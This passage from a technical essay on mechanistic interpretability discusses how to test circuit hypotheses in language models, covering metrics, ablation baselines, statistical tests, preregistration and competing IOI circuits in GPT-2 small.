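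Tests of necessity need a baseline, because removing many components harms almost any behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared the accuracy lost by ablating a circuit with the accuracy lost by ablating a random set with the same number and mix of components. They used zero ablation, then repeated the experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

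### What each metric ignores

The logit difference does not change when an intervention raises or lowers both answers' logits equally, or when it changes only the logits of other tokens. It can also increase because the wrong answer's logit fell, even if the right answer's logit did not rise.

Probability takes the other tokens into account, but how much it changes depends strongly on where it starts. If the other logits stay fixed, adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 1% to about 7%, or from 30% to about 76%. Probability can also hide harmful components. GPT-2 small has two heads that make the right name less likely. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right name had a probability of only 3% in the corrupted run, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most three points. They detected both heads with the logit difference, but only one with probability.

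Loss is usually the negative log probability of the correct token, so it ignores how the remaining probability is divided among wrong tokens. It also compares the circuit's output with the correct answer rather than with the model's output, so a circuit can achieve a lower loss than the model by correctly predicting tokens that the model gets wrong.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the complete output distributions before and after the intervention, $P$ and $Q$:

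$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $t$. KL divergence captures every change in the output, but not whether the change helped or hurt, or whether it is related to the task.

These invented numbers show how the metrics can disagree about the same intervention, for a model with only four possible next tokens:

| Output | Mary | John | the | a | Logit difference | Loss | KL divergence |
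|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 5% | 30% | 15% | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Both names' logits fall equally | 34% | 3% | 41% | 21% | 2.30 | 1.06 | 0.06 |
| Only John's logit falls | 52% | 1% | 31% | 16% | 4.61 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| "the" and "a" trade places | 50% | 5% | 15% | 30% | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

The last change has the largest KL divergence, although it has nothing to do with choosing a name. The logit difference is the natural metric for a claim about that choice, but reporting the two logits separately also makes sense. KL divergence is the right metric for a claim about the model's whole prediction.

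### Averages and the 87% figure

Any of these metrics can mislead if we average before comparing. Here are two prompts with invented logit differences:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Absolute error | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 250% |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 | 137.5% |

The circuit is badly wrong on both prompts, but the errors cancel, so the two averages match exactly. Averaging the absolute errors reveals the problem. Averaging the percentages gives 137.5%, which is hard to interpret.

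Sometimes a researcher wants effects to cancel. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of asking a model which of two animals is bigger. Part of the model may favour the more common word. Adding the same questions with "smaller" cancels that preference on average and leaves the effect of information about the animals' sizes. The researcher should then state that the hypothesis concerns only the average.

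As a formula, normalised faithfulness is

$$\text{normalised faithfulness} = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

Here $F$ is the average metric, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the baseline, which is the model with everything ablated. For IOI, Wang and colleagues report a gap of 0.46 between the model's average logit difference of 3.56 and the circuit's, which is therefore 3.10. With a baseline of zero, the score is 3.10/3.56, or 87%.

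Zero is a sensible baseline here because only attention heads move information between positions. With every head ablated, the output could not depend on which names are in the prompt, so the average difference over random names would be about zero.

The 87% is a comparison of averages, so it has the weakness described above. It also doesn't measure how much of the mechanism the circuit includes. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right name, and its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's. Leaving out the heads that push against the right name raises the logit difference, which can offset the loss from leaving out helpful heads.

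### How much the scores depend on these choices

Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 how fragile the IOI score is. They list six choices in any such test:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths
- what to put in their place
- which token positions to include
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to act on the circuit or on everything outside it

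No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed had made the same choices throughout.

They then varied the IOI test. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every position gave lower scores than respecting the positions in the hypothesis. Ablating connections gave higher scores than ablating heads. Some versions scored above 100% and others below 0%. The version closest to the published hypothesis, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median well above 100%, so the circuit typically exceeded the full model on this metric. Scores also varied widely between prompts under a single method. The 87% score therefore depends on the test as well as the circuit, though this doesn't refute the list of heads.

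Later work found a similar problem with automated searches. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) compared two ways of testing a circuit made up of selected connections. One test kept only those connections, while the other kept every outgoing connection from the components involved. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second test, but the increase came from connections that were not part of the hypothesis.

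The broadest evidence so far is Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity*, from August 2026. Mahale varied seven choices in the search for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and turned each circuit into a short statement, such as "early layers, distributed". The statement records which layers dominate and how large the circuit is. Two random combinations of settings gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The table shows how often they still differed when both combinations shared one setting:

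| Setting held fixed | Statements that still differ |
|---|---|
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Search method | 70.2% |
| Threshold for circuit size | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |

Some pairs of statements differ only in circuit size and so don't contradict each other. But the two most common statements did conflict, since one attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers (41% of cases) and the other mainly to late layers (28%). When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statement, 27.1% of pairs still differed on the layers. For random circuits of matched size, the figure was 38.2%, so the searches did find something, but not reliably enough to settle where the behaviour happens.

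One objection is that the searches may merely sample from many equivalent circuits. Makou and colleagues found evidence for this in a copying task, where they extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models using tokens of different frequencies. The circuits looked different, but connections found with one group of tokens also worked for the others, and the models' internal activations could be swapped between groups.

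Mahale argues that equivalent circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Pairs of IOI circuits agreed on 60% of these outcomes, almost exactly what chance would produce given their accuracy. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. This is good evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable, but weaker evidence that they contain different mechanisms, because many of the smallest circuits were barely more accurate than chance, and the largest were right about 95% of the time, so they made few errors on which they could differ.

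The exact rates may not carry over to other models or tasks, since Mahale studied only one of each. Also, 52% of the combinations produced no circuit that met the threshold. These combinations were unevenly spread across the four metrics, so one metric accounts for about half of the remaining results.

### Write the sentence first

The safest order is to write the claim as a sentence, then choose the intervention that would make it false, and then choose a metric that registers the failure. Here are some examples:

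| Sentence | Intervention | Metric | Result that would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model needs some output from head 9.9 to choose the right name | Set the head's output to zero | Logit difference | The logit difference stays the same |
| The S-inhibition heads carry the position of the repeated name | Insert their output from a prompt that changes only that position | Logit difference | The logit difference stays the same |
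| The listed heads are enough to choose between the names on most prompts | Replace all other heads with averages over three-name sentences | Error in the logit difference on each prompt | Most prompts exceed the permitted error |
| Head 5.6 helps the model recognise numbers | Insert its output from a prompt with a word in place of the number | Share of numerical completions | The share stays the same |

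Researchers should fix these choices before seeing the results and report every replacement, direction and metric they tried, including those that gave worse scores. If the claim holds only under mean ablation over three-name sentences, the written claim should include that condition.

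## Predictions and the results that would refute them

After choosing an intervention and a metric, a researcher still has to say what result they expect. The prediction "Ablating head 9.9 will hurt performance" is a poor test. Removing almost any part of a network can hurt performance a little, so the prediction would probably come true even if the hypothesis were false.

### What makes a prediction risky

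The philosopher Karl Popper called a prediction risky when we would expect it to fail if the hypothesis were false. To be risky, a prediction about a circuit usually needs a direction, a size or range, and a baseline. The baseline is what would happen anyway, such as the drop in performance from ablating the same number of random heads or the error rate on unaltered prompts.

A specific prediction can provide much stronger evidence for a hypothesis than a vague one. Suppose a vague prediction would come true 95% of the time if the hypothesis is right and 80% of the time if it is wrong. A success multiplies the odds in favour of the hypothesis by 95/80, or about 1.2. Suppose a specific prediction would come true 60% of the time if the hypothesis is right and 5% of the time if it is wrong. The 60% is lower than 95% because the researcher could misjudge the size of the effect, but a success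 multiplies the odds by 60/5, or 12.

Unlike a success, a failure changes the odds more when the prediction is vague. The odds fall by a factor of 4 if the vague prediction fails, but only by about 2.4 if the specific one does. It therefore makes sense to predict both a direction and a size, and to score them separately.

A good way to make a prediction about a language model specific is to state which wrong answer will appear and how often. General damage to the IOI circuit should push the logit difference towards zero, because the model loses the information it needs to choose between the names. Inserting S-inhibition output with both the position and the name inverted should instead give "John" about the same advantage that "Mary" had. The logit difference was 3.55 before this change, so the prediction is roughly −3.55. Wang and colleagues measured −3.16, which general damage would be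 unlikely to produce. Their paper does not give a number predicted beforehand, so the test was less risky than it could have been.

Predictions are most useful where two explanations disagree. Lee and colleagues give an example from machine translation, where a model may use professions as a proxy for gender or represent gender directly. Both explanations are reproducible, so repeating the original analysis can't show which is correct, but they predict different results for inputs unlike the original ones.

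### The duplicate-name test

According to the IOI hypothesis, GPT-2 small finds the right name by detecting the repeated one and avoiding it. Repeating the right name too should therefore make the model choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting an unrelated sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two clauses. As a control, they used the same templates with the extra sentence about John instead.

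| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | Prefers "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |

The control rules out the explanation that any extra sentence confuses the model. The test also has a clear direction, a baseline of 0.7% and a named wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues predicted only that the model would be confused, not how often it would err, so an error rate of 5% might also have counted as a success. If the model discarded both repeated names and then guessed between them, it would prefer "John" about 50% of the time, well above the observed 23.4%.

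The test also provides little evidence about particular heads, because the prediction follows from the informal explanation alone. Wang and colleagues admit that people could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit, given enough effort, and that they don't fully understand why the prompts work. On these prompts, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a pattern that cannot occur in the prompts used to find the circuit.

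This observation suggests a prediction that does depend on the circuit. Suppose the errors occur because the S-inhibition heads read from the second "Mary". We could replace the values they read there with values from a prompt whose extra sentence names someone else:

> The replacement in the S-inhibition heads will reduce the share of prompts on which the model prefers "John" from 23.4% to below 5%. The same replacement in four random heads from layers 7 and 8 will leave the share above 20%. If the share stays above 15% after the replacement in the S-inhibition heads, the explanation is wrong.

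The thresholds are only examples. A result between 5% and 15% would support the direction of the prediction but not its size.

### Five tests with stated null hypotheses

Wang and colleagues measured how closely their circuit matched the model, but had no reference distribution for judging whether a score was unusually good. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, addressed this with five statistical tests. Each tests a claim, called the null hypothesis, which they rejected if data at least as extreme as those observed would have less than a 5% chance of occurring were the claim true.

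| Test | Null hypothesis | To pass, the circuit needs the test to |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outscore each other on a prompt | Keep the null |
| Independence | The model's scores without the circuit are unrelated to its original scores | Keep the null |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge would, in over 90% of comparisons | Keep the null for every edge |
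| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit in less than 90% of comparisons | Reject the null |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit in at most 90% of comparisons | Reject the null |

For the equivalence test, let $\Delta$ be the circuit's score on a prompt minus the model's. The null hypothesis is

$$\left|\,P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right| < \epsilon$$

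Shi and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, so the circuit should outscore the model on 40% to 60% of prompts. This test ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that scores very slightly lower than the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the rest passes.

The independence test removes the circuit and measures any relationship, linear or not, that remains between the model's new scores and its original ones. It then shuffles the original scores many times to estimate how often a relationship that strong appears by chance.

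The minimality test needs examples of irrelevant edges, but nobody knows in advance which edges are irrelevant. Shi and colleagues therefore add a random path to the circuit, assume the path does nothing useful, and remove one of its edges. They repeat this at least 1,000 times and compare the changes in score with the change from removing an edge of the original circuit. They correct for the number of edges tested, since testing many edges would otherwise produce false alarms.

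The remaining two tests compare the circuit with 100 random circuits, whose size the experimenter can vary to make the test easier or harder.

Shi and colleagues applied the three stricter tests (equivalence, independence and minimality) to six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a compiler that turns a written program into a transformer, so their correct circuits were known. The other four came from trained models. Among these, the induction circuit continues repeated sequences, the docstring circuit predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code, and the greater-than circuit completes phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The percentages show how often each circuit outscored the full model.

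| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion of "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, reversing a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail | Unclear |

The caption of the original results table describes a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, which would turn passes into failures. The text treats a tick as a pass, and the detailed figures agree. It is unclear whether the docstring circuit passes the minimality test. The main text says it does, but an appendix says it fails and that fewer than half of its edges stand out from irrelevant ones.

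Shi and colleagues removed about 50% of the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% in the IOI circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. This refutes the claim that every edge is needed, but not the claim that the circuits contain what the model uses. The IOI circuit's faithfulness also rose and fell as they removed more edges, probably because some of its heads lower the model's score for the correct name.

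The circuits did better in comparisons with random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than those containing 30%. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing an equally large random set of edges from outside the circuit. When the random sets could include edges from anywhere in the model, the docstring circuit failed this test and the others passed.

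### When passing means little

In the three stricter tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit meets the ideal. Passing therefore means only that the data did not refute this claim, possibly because there were too few data. Shi and colleagues did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests make Type II errors, meaning that they miss a real failure.

The equivalence test can miss a large failure when it uses few prompts. The IOI circuit outscored the model on 24% of prompts, far outside the permitted range. We estimate that the test would reject equivalence for such a circuit only about 26% of the time with 20 prompts, but almost always with 200. The induction circuit's pass on independence is therefore weaker evidence than its failure on equivalence.

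One remedy is to reverse the burden of proof by making the null hypothesis that the circuit differs from the model by more than the permitted amount. The researcher then needs enough data to reject it, so a small sample makes the test harder to pass.

Another way to check a test is to run it on something known to be wrong. *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, by Jordan McCann, does this when testing an explanation of a small transformer that tracks nested brackets. McCann made a decoy by averaging the output weights for neighbouring nesting depths. The measured error was 977 times as large for the decoy as for the real network, so the test can at least detect a fault of that kind. Running it on a subtler decoy would reveal more about the test's limits.

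### What a failed prediction refutes

A failed prediction does not automatically refute a circuit hypothesis. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment can only test a hypothesis together with the other assumptions used to derive the prediction. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which.

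If the extra sentence about Mary had left the error rate at 0.7%, the reason might have been that GPT-2 small doesn't rely on repetition. But the code might also have read the logits at the wrong position, or the templates might have contained a mistake.

W. V. Quine argued in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) that we can keep any statement if we are willing to change enough of our other beliefs. Researchers can likewise defend any circuit hypothesis against a failed prediction by blaming the prompts. To prevent this, they should list their auxiliary assumptions, plan a check for each one that does not depend on the hypothesis being right, and decide beforehand what to do if a check fails.

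| Assumption | Check |
|---|---|
| The counterfactual prompts change only what they should | Confirm that the full model gives the expected answer on them |
| The metric registers the behaviour | Confirm that the intact and fully ablated models get clearly different scores |
| The code patches the right activations | Patch a prompt with its own activations, which should change nothing, then patch in the whole of another run, which should give that run's output |
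| The intervention does not cause general damage | Test an unrelated ability |
| Arbitrary cut-offs do not decide the result | Repeat the analysis with different cut-offs |

Mahale ran the last kind of check in the study of the IOI search. The written conclusions depended partly on the boundaries between circuit sizes, so Mahale scaled these boundaries to between half and twice their original values. The share of conclusions that differed stayed between 72.3% and 74.5%, so the choice of boundaries hardly affected the result.

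Sometimes a check shows that the experiment is misleading. Shi and colleagues found that when they replaced activations with ones from matched counterfactual prompts, ablating the whole model did less damage than ablating only the IOI or greater-than circuit. This did not happen when they replaced activations with zeros. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

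Li and Sreedhar (2026) built such checks into their plan for *Natural Ungrokking*, a study of how small language models learn a rule and then lose it during training. One model learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she". After 925 training steps, it got 94% of such test items right, but by step 3,500 it got almost none right, although the training data still supported the rule.

In one experiment, Li and Sreedhar changed "she" to "he" after girls' names in the training data and predicted that the rule would disappear. At a medium dose, it disappeared in all three runs. But the edit also damaged two unrelated abilities in two of the runs, so under the plan they counted the result as invalid rather than a success. They also checked their code by writing a second evaluation program from the registered text. The two programs had to agree on made-up data before they read the real results.

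These checks did not catch everything. Li and Sreedhar's theory used how often the training text supported a rule to predict whether the rule would survive. Their program for counting this support recognised only single-token names and found no girls' names in the web text. This may be partly why the theory's two ranking predictions failed, but Li and Sreedhar still recorded them as failures.

### Predictions fixed before the data

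Preregistration means recording predictions and an analysis plan before seeing the data. This makes it harder to present a surprising result as the expected one, or to try many analyses and report only the one that worked.

Circuit research is especially vulnerable to the second problem because experiments are quick and easy to run. Shi and colleagues' software can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one graphics card. If a useless circuit has a 5% chance of passing a test, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts will pass. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are this easy to run. Researchers may still explore, but they should label the results as exploratory.

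Li and Sreedhar registered 42 predictions, of which 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored because a validity check failed. One prediction missed its threshold by 0.008 and still counted as a failure. They labelled their analyses of individual attention heads as exploratory and did not score them.

They also named seven falsifiers, outcomes that would count heavily against a group of predictions, and two of them occurred. In one case, a prediction about the mechanism assumed that accuracy would end below 50% in every run on web text, but one run ended at 77%. In the other, the rule did not recover in any valid run when they added supporting examples to the training data, even at three times the density at which it survives in another dataset. This failure became one of the paper's main findings, that the rule is easy to destroy but hard to restore.

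Some successes were less impressive than others. Li and Sreedhar predicted that larger doses of the "he" edit would weaken the rule more, and four measurements fell in the predicted order. They point out that this would happen by chance one time in 24, so they put more weight on having also fixed the direction, threshold and falsifier in advance.

*LawKAN* (2026), a study of network layers with a built-in mathematical law, scores the direction and size of its predicted effects separately. Of 130 predictions, 83 met their thresholds, 14 had the right direction but missed the threshold, 29 failed, and 4 were inconclusive or untested. Counting the 14 partial results as successes would have raised the success rate from 64% to 75%.

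Fixing a threshold in advance does not make a test risky if the result can't miss it. For the bracket-tracking network, McCann set four thresholds before the analysis:

| Measure | Threshold | Result | Could it have failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the outputs of the model and the algorithm | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | Yes |
| Difference between the weights of the model and its description | Below 0.001 | 0 | No |
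| Correlation between predicted and measured patching effects | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | No |
| Correlation between predicted and measured ablation effects | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | No |

The only test that could have failed missed its threshold by a factor of 1.74, and McCann reported this without changing the threshold. The weights matched the description because McCann had built the description from them.

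For the two correlations, McCann originally planned to predict patching effects with attribution patching, a quick estimate from gradients. Across five training runs, the correlations between these estimates and the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, far below the threshold. McCann then switched to integrated gradients, whose predictions equal the measured effects by a mathematical identity, apart from small numerical errors, so the plan could no longer fail the test. McCann explains this openly and treats the passes only as checks on the code.

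The thresholds were more informative when McCann used the description of one network to predict ablation effects in four separately trained networks. The correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. These failures led to the paper's main hypothesis, that separately trained networks represent the same information in rotated coordinates.

Mahale drafted two abstracts before the main experiment, one for each possible outcome. This guarded against a one-sided write-up and meant that neither result could appear as a surprise.

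### Records that others can check

Readers can trust a preregistration only as far as they can trust its date. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), which compares ways of prompting a language model, acknowledges that the exact time of its plan is recorded only in a private repository, with no independent timestamp. The paper also prints a hash of the plan, a short string that would change if anyone edited the file. Readers can use the hash to check that a copy of the plan is genuine, but not that the plan existed before the experiment.

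Li and Sreedhar have released their registration document and its version history, which helps, but the history comes from their own repository, and common version-control software lets users set the date of an entry. Researchers can make the date harder to fake by depositing the plan with an independent registry, or by publishing its hash somewhere public before they collect data. Neither step stops someone from running the experiment first and registering it afterwards. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* accepts that dishonest researchers can lie, but argues that a record makes deception riskier and easier to detect, especially if researchers also share raw outputs and code.

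*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes that researchers develop shared guidelines for checking one another's claims. Its example for activation patching has ten steps:

1. Define the behaviour and the hypotheses.
2. Collect the model version, code, prompts, random seeds and metrics.
3. Check that the prompts are relevant and do not leak the answer.
4. Confirm that the corrupted prompts are realistic and change the behaviour.
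5. Check that the metric fits the hypothesis.
6. Check that the patched components match the causal claim.
7. Measure the clean and corrupted baselines before patching.
8. Reproduce some of the results.
9. Repeat the analysis with other metrics, corruptions, seeds and prompts.
10. Review the causal interpretation and record its limitations.

The paper illustrates the process with an imaginary study of a model that flags possible heart attacks from patients' descriptions. The prompts are sound, the baselines behave as expected and the auditors can reproduce the main results. But the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors compare the logits for "urgent" and "non-urgent", several components that the study had identified as important have no effect or the opposite effect, so the causal claim fails.

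The proposal would also link each published claim to the assumptions and experiments it depends on. If one of these turned out to be wrong, the system would mark the claim as doubtful and alert people who follow it. This would be useful for research on circuits because many studies share the same prompts, code and methods. However, the paper warns against treating any such list as a definitive test of quality, because an audit may leave out the check that matters.

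## Different circuits and algorithms that fit the same evidence

A hypothesis can pass every planned test even though several others would have passed too. An early sign of this problem appeared in the IOI circuit, when Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues repeated path patching on the damaged model, they found that other heads were now copying the name. They selected the eight with the largest direct effect and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, only four behave much like name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the first "John", and one seems to copy the subject of each clause.

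Wang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that dropout causes the backups. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one part.

Backup heads make it harder to say what a circuit should include. A researcher who studies only the intact model will probably leave the backups out, and the resulting circuit may still reproduce the model's behaviour well.

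### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues therefore added two criteria to faithfulness. Faithfulness requires the average logit differences of the circuit and the full model, $F(C)$ and $F(M)$, to be close. Completeness requires them to stay close when we damage both in the same way. If $C \setminus K$ means the circuit without the components in $K$, then for every set $K \subseteq C$,

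$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right| \text{ is small.}$$

Minimality requires every component $v$ in the circuit to matter in some situation. For each $v$ there must be a set $K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$ such that

$$\left|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\right| \text{ is large.}$$

Suppose a model contains two identical, separate circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and either is enough for the task. Each circuit needs all of its parts to work. Let $F$ be 1 when the model succeeds at the task and 0 when it fails.

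| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C_1$ | Yes, both score 1 | No, removing $C_1$ leaves the circuit at 0 and the model at 1 | Yes, removing any part lowers the score to 0 |
| $C_1$ and $C_2$ | Yes, both score 1 | Yes | Yes, once we remove the other circuit first |

The last cell shows why minimality needs the set $K$. Each part of $C_1$ is essential once $C_2$ has been removed, but removing one part while $C_2$ is intact has no effect, so we might conclude that the part is useless.

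Nobody can check completeness on every subset of a large circuit. Even if we ignore token positions, the 26 heads in the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets, each class of heads (such as all the name movers), and ten subsets found by a greedy search, which added one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The gaps were small for the random subsets and the classes. The greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. (The circuit's faithfulness score is also 87%, but this is a coincidence.)

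Completeness is a claim about every subset, so a single large gap refutes it. Ten random subsets are a weak test, because if 1% of all subsets had a large gap, ten random draws would miss them all about 90% of the time. The sets from the greedy search usually mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain what they had in common.

The easier checks still clearly exposed gaps in the simpler circuit, which has no backup or opposing heads, even though it was more faithful than the full circuit. The greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits, so it could not distinguish between them.

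Wang and colleagues tested minimality by disabling a set $K$ of other components before removing the component in question. They found a suitable $K$ for every component, but removing some components changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. A later test found that about 20% of the circuit's edges can be removed with little effect. This does not contradict the minimality result, because the later test did not disable possible substitutes first.

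### Counting explanations in small networks

Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tried removing every possible combination of neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer on all validation data.

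They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, but a single neuron can fit more than one gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are true. It computes OR if we count activations above 0.5 as true, and AND if we raise the threshold to 1.5. Later neurons rule out some combinations of interpretations, but the 85 circuits still had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

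Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tested two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and found 159 places where one or the other fitted with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Both algorithms fitted, so even a perfect score did not show which one the network used.

Larger networks had more competing explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

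These totals don't transfer directly to language models. The circuits only had to give the right answers, and the possible inputs were two binary digits with some noise. A hypothesis about GPT-2 small has to explain graded outputs on thousands of sentences, which should rule out many rivals. However, Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

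### Two IOI circuits with little in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in GPT-2. They mainly studied sheaves, a strict kind of circuit that must do the task when every connection outside it is set to zero. After finding one sheaf for IOI, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

| | First circuit | Second circuit |
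|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Accuracy here means ranking the right name above the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The two circuits share 96 connections, 4.1% of the connections that appear in at least one of them. On eight other benchmarks, mostly about grammar, the overlap between two such circuits was 5% to 11%.

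Chen and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance. For IOI, though, two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46 connections, and the actual overlap is about twice that.

Chen and colleagues then ran 20 searches for IOI circuits. The resulting circuits had an average accuracy of 99.6%, but only 11 connections appeared in all of them. From this and similar results on other tasks, they conclude that a language model contains many competing mechanisms for the same task. They say these mechanisms are all active in normal use, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage.

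Some of Chen and colleagues' results instead suggest that the circuits share a core. The 11 common connections alone scored over 90%, and the model without them did little better than guessing. Three of the 11 form a single route from the input through the first MLP layer and head 10.7 to the output, which scored 86.7% alone. When the researchers barred the search from using these three connections, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%.

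They reply that none of the three is essential. Removing any one of them from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher. They also found sparse circuits that worked without the core when they searched separately on prompts with each name order. This is good evidence that no single connection is indispensable. But removing any two of the three cut the full model's accuracy to about 31%, even though more than 32,000 other connections were intact. If the model had many independent mechanisms running in parallel, we would expect the remaining ones to keep it working.

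It is also unclear whether the intact model uses these circuits in the same way. According to Wang and colleagues, head 10.7 lowers the scores of the names it attends to. When everything else is set to zero, it might choose correctly by suppressing the repeated name more strongly, just because that name occurs twice. This is a guess, but a circuit that succeeds alone may be using a shortcut that matters little in the full model.

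Part of the disagreement between circuits depends on how much of the model's output the researcher requires them to match. With another search method, Chen and colleagues first required circuits only to choose the right name, and the lowest overlap between any two was 6%. When they required circuits to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap rose to 34%.

### Different circuits with the same function

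Makou and colleagues set out to test whether a model handles rare and common words by different mechanisms. In their copying task, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to predict D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a mixture of all four, and ran the search on three fresh samples for each.

In the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, circuits from different word-frequency bands shared 36.6% of their connections, while circuits from different samples of the same band shared only 38.5%. Word frequency had a real but tiny effect. Most of the variation appeared even without a change of band, so the low overlap between bands is not good evidence of specialisation.

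To test whether the remaining differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those that distinguished one band's circuit. Adding these in Pythia-1.4b raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band they came from and by 73.3 points on the others. If the connections had been specialised for their own band, the second figure would have been much lower. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band.

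Looking only for connections shared by every condition would have missed this similarity. In Pythia-1.4b, the connections present in all five conditions retained only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding those present in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model except the smallest. The shrinking overlap across 20 searches in "All Circuits Lead to Rome" could therefore understate how much the circuits have in common.

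Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect real differences. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying a word from the prompt or looking up the answer in a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first word. In six models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention and lookup on MLP layers. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections, circuits for different rules shared 21%, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The two rules were deliberately very different, so the tests might still miss subtler differences.

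The two studies agree that researchers should not treat a single discovered circuit as the unique mechanism for a task, but they disagree about why. Chen and colleagues attribute the variety to the model, which in their view has many mechanisms for the same task. Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible sources:

- The search is unstable and returns different connections on different runs.
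- Several small subgraphs can reproduce the same computation.
- The model has several independent pathways.

They say that their evidence supports the first two and is compatible with the third, but does not establish it. This seems the safer conclusion for IOI as well. Low overlap shows the circuits contain different connections, but we would need to know what those connections compute before counting the circuits as different mechanisms.

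### Two accounts of how a network multiplies permutations

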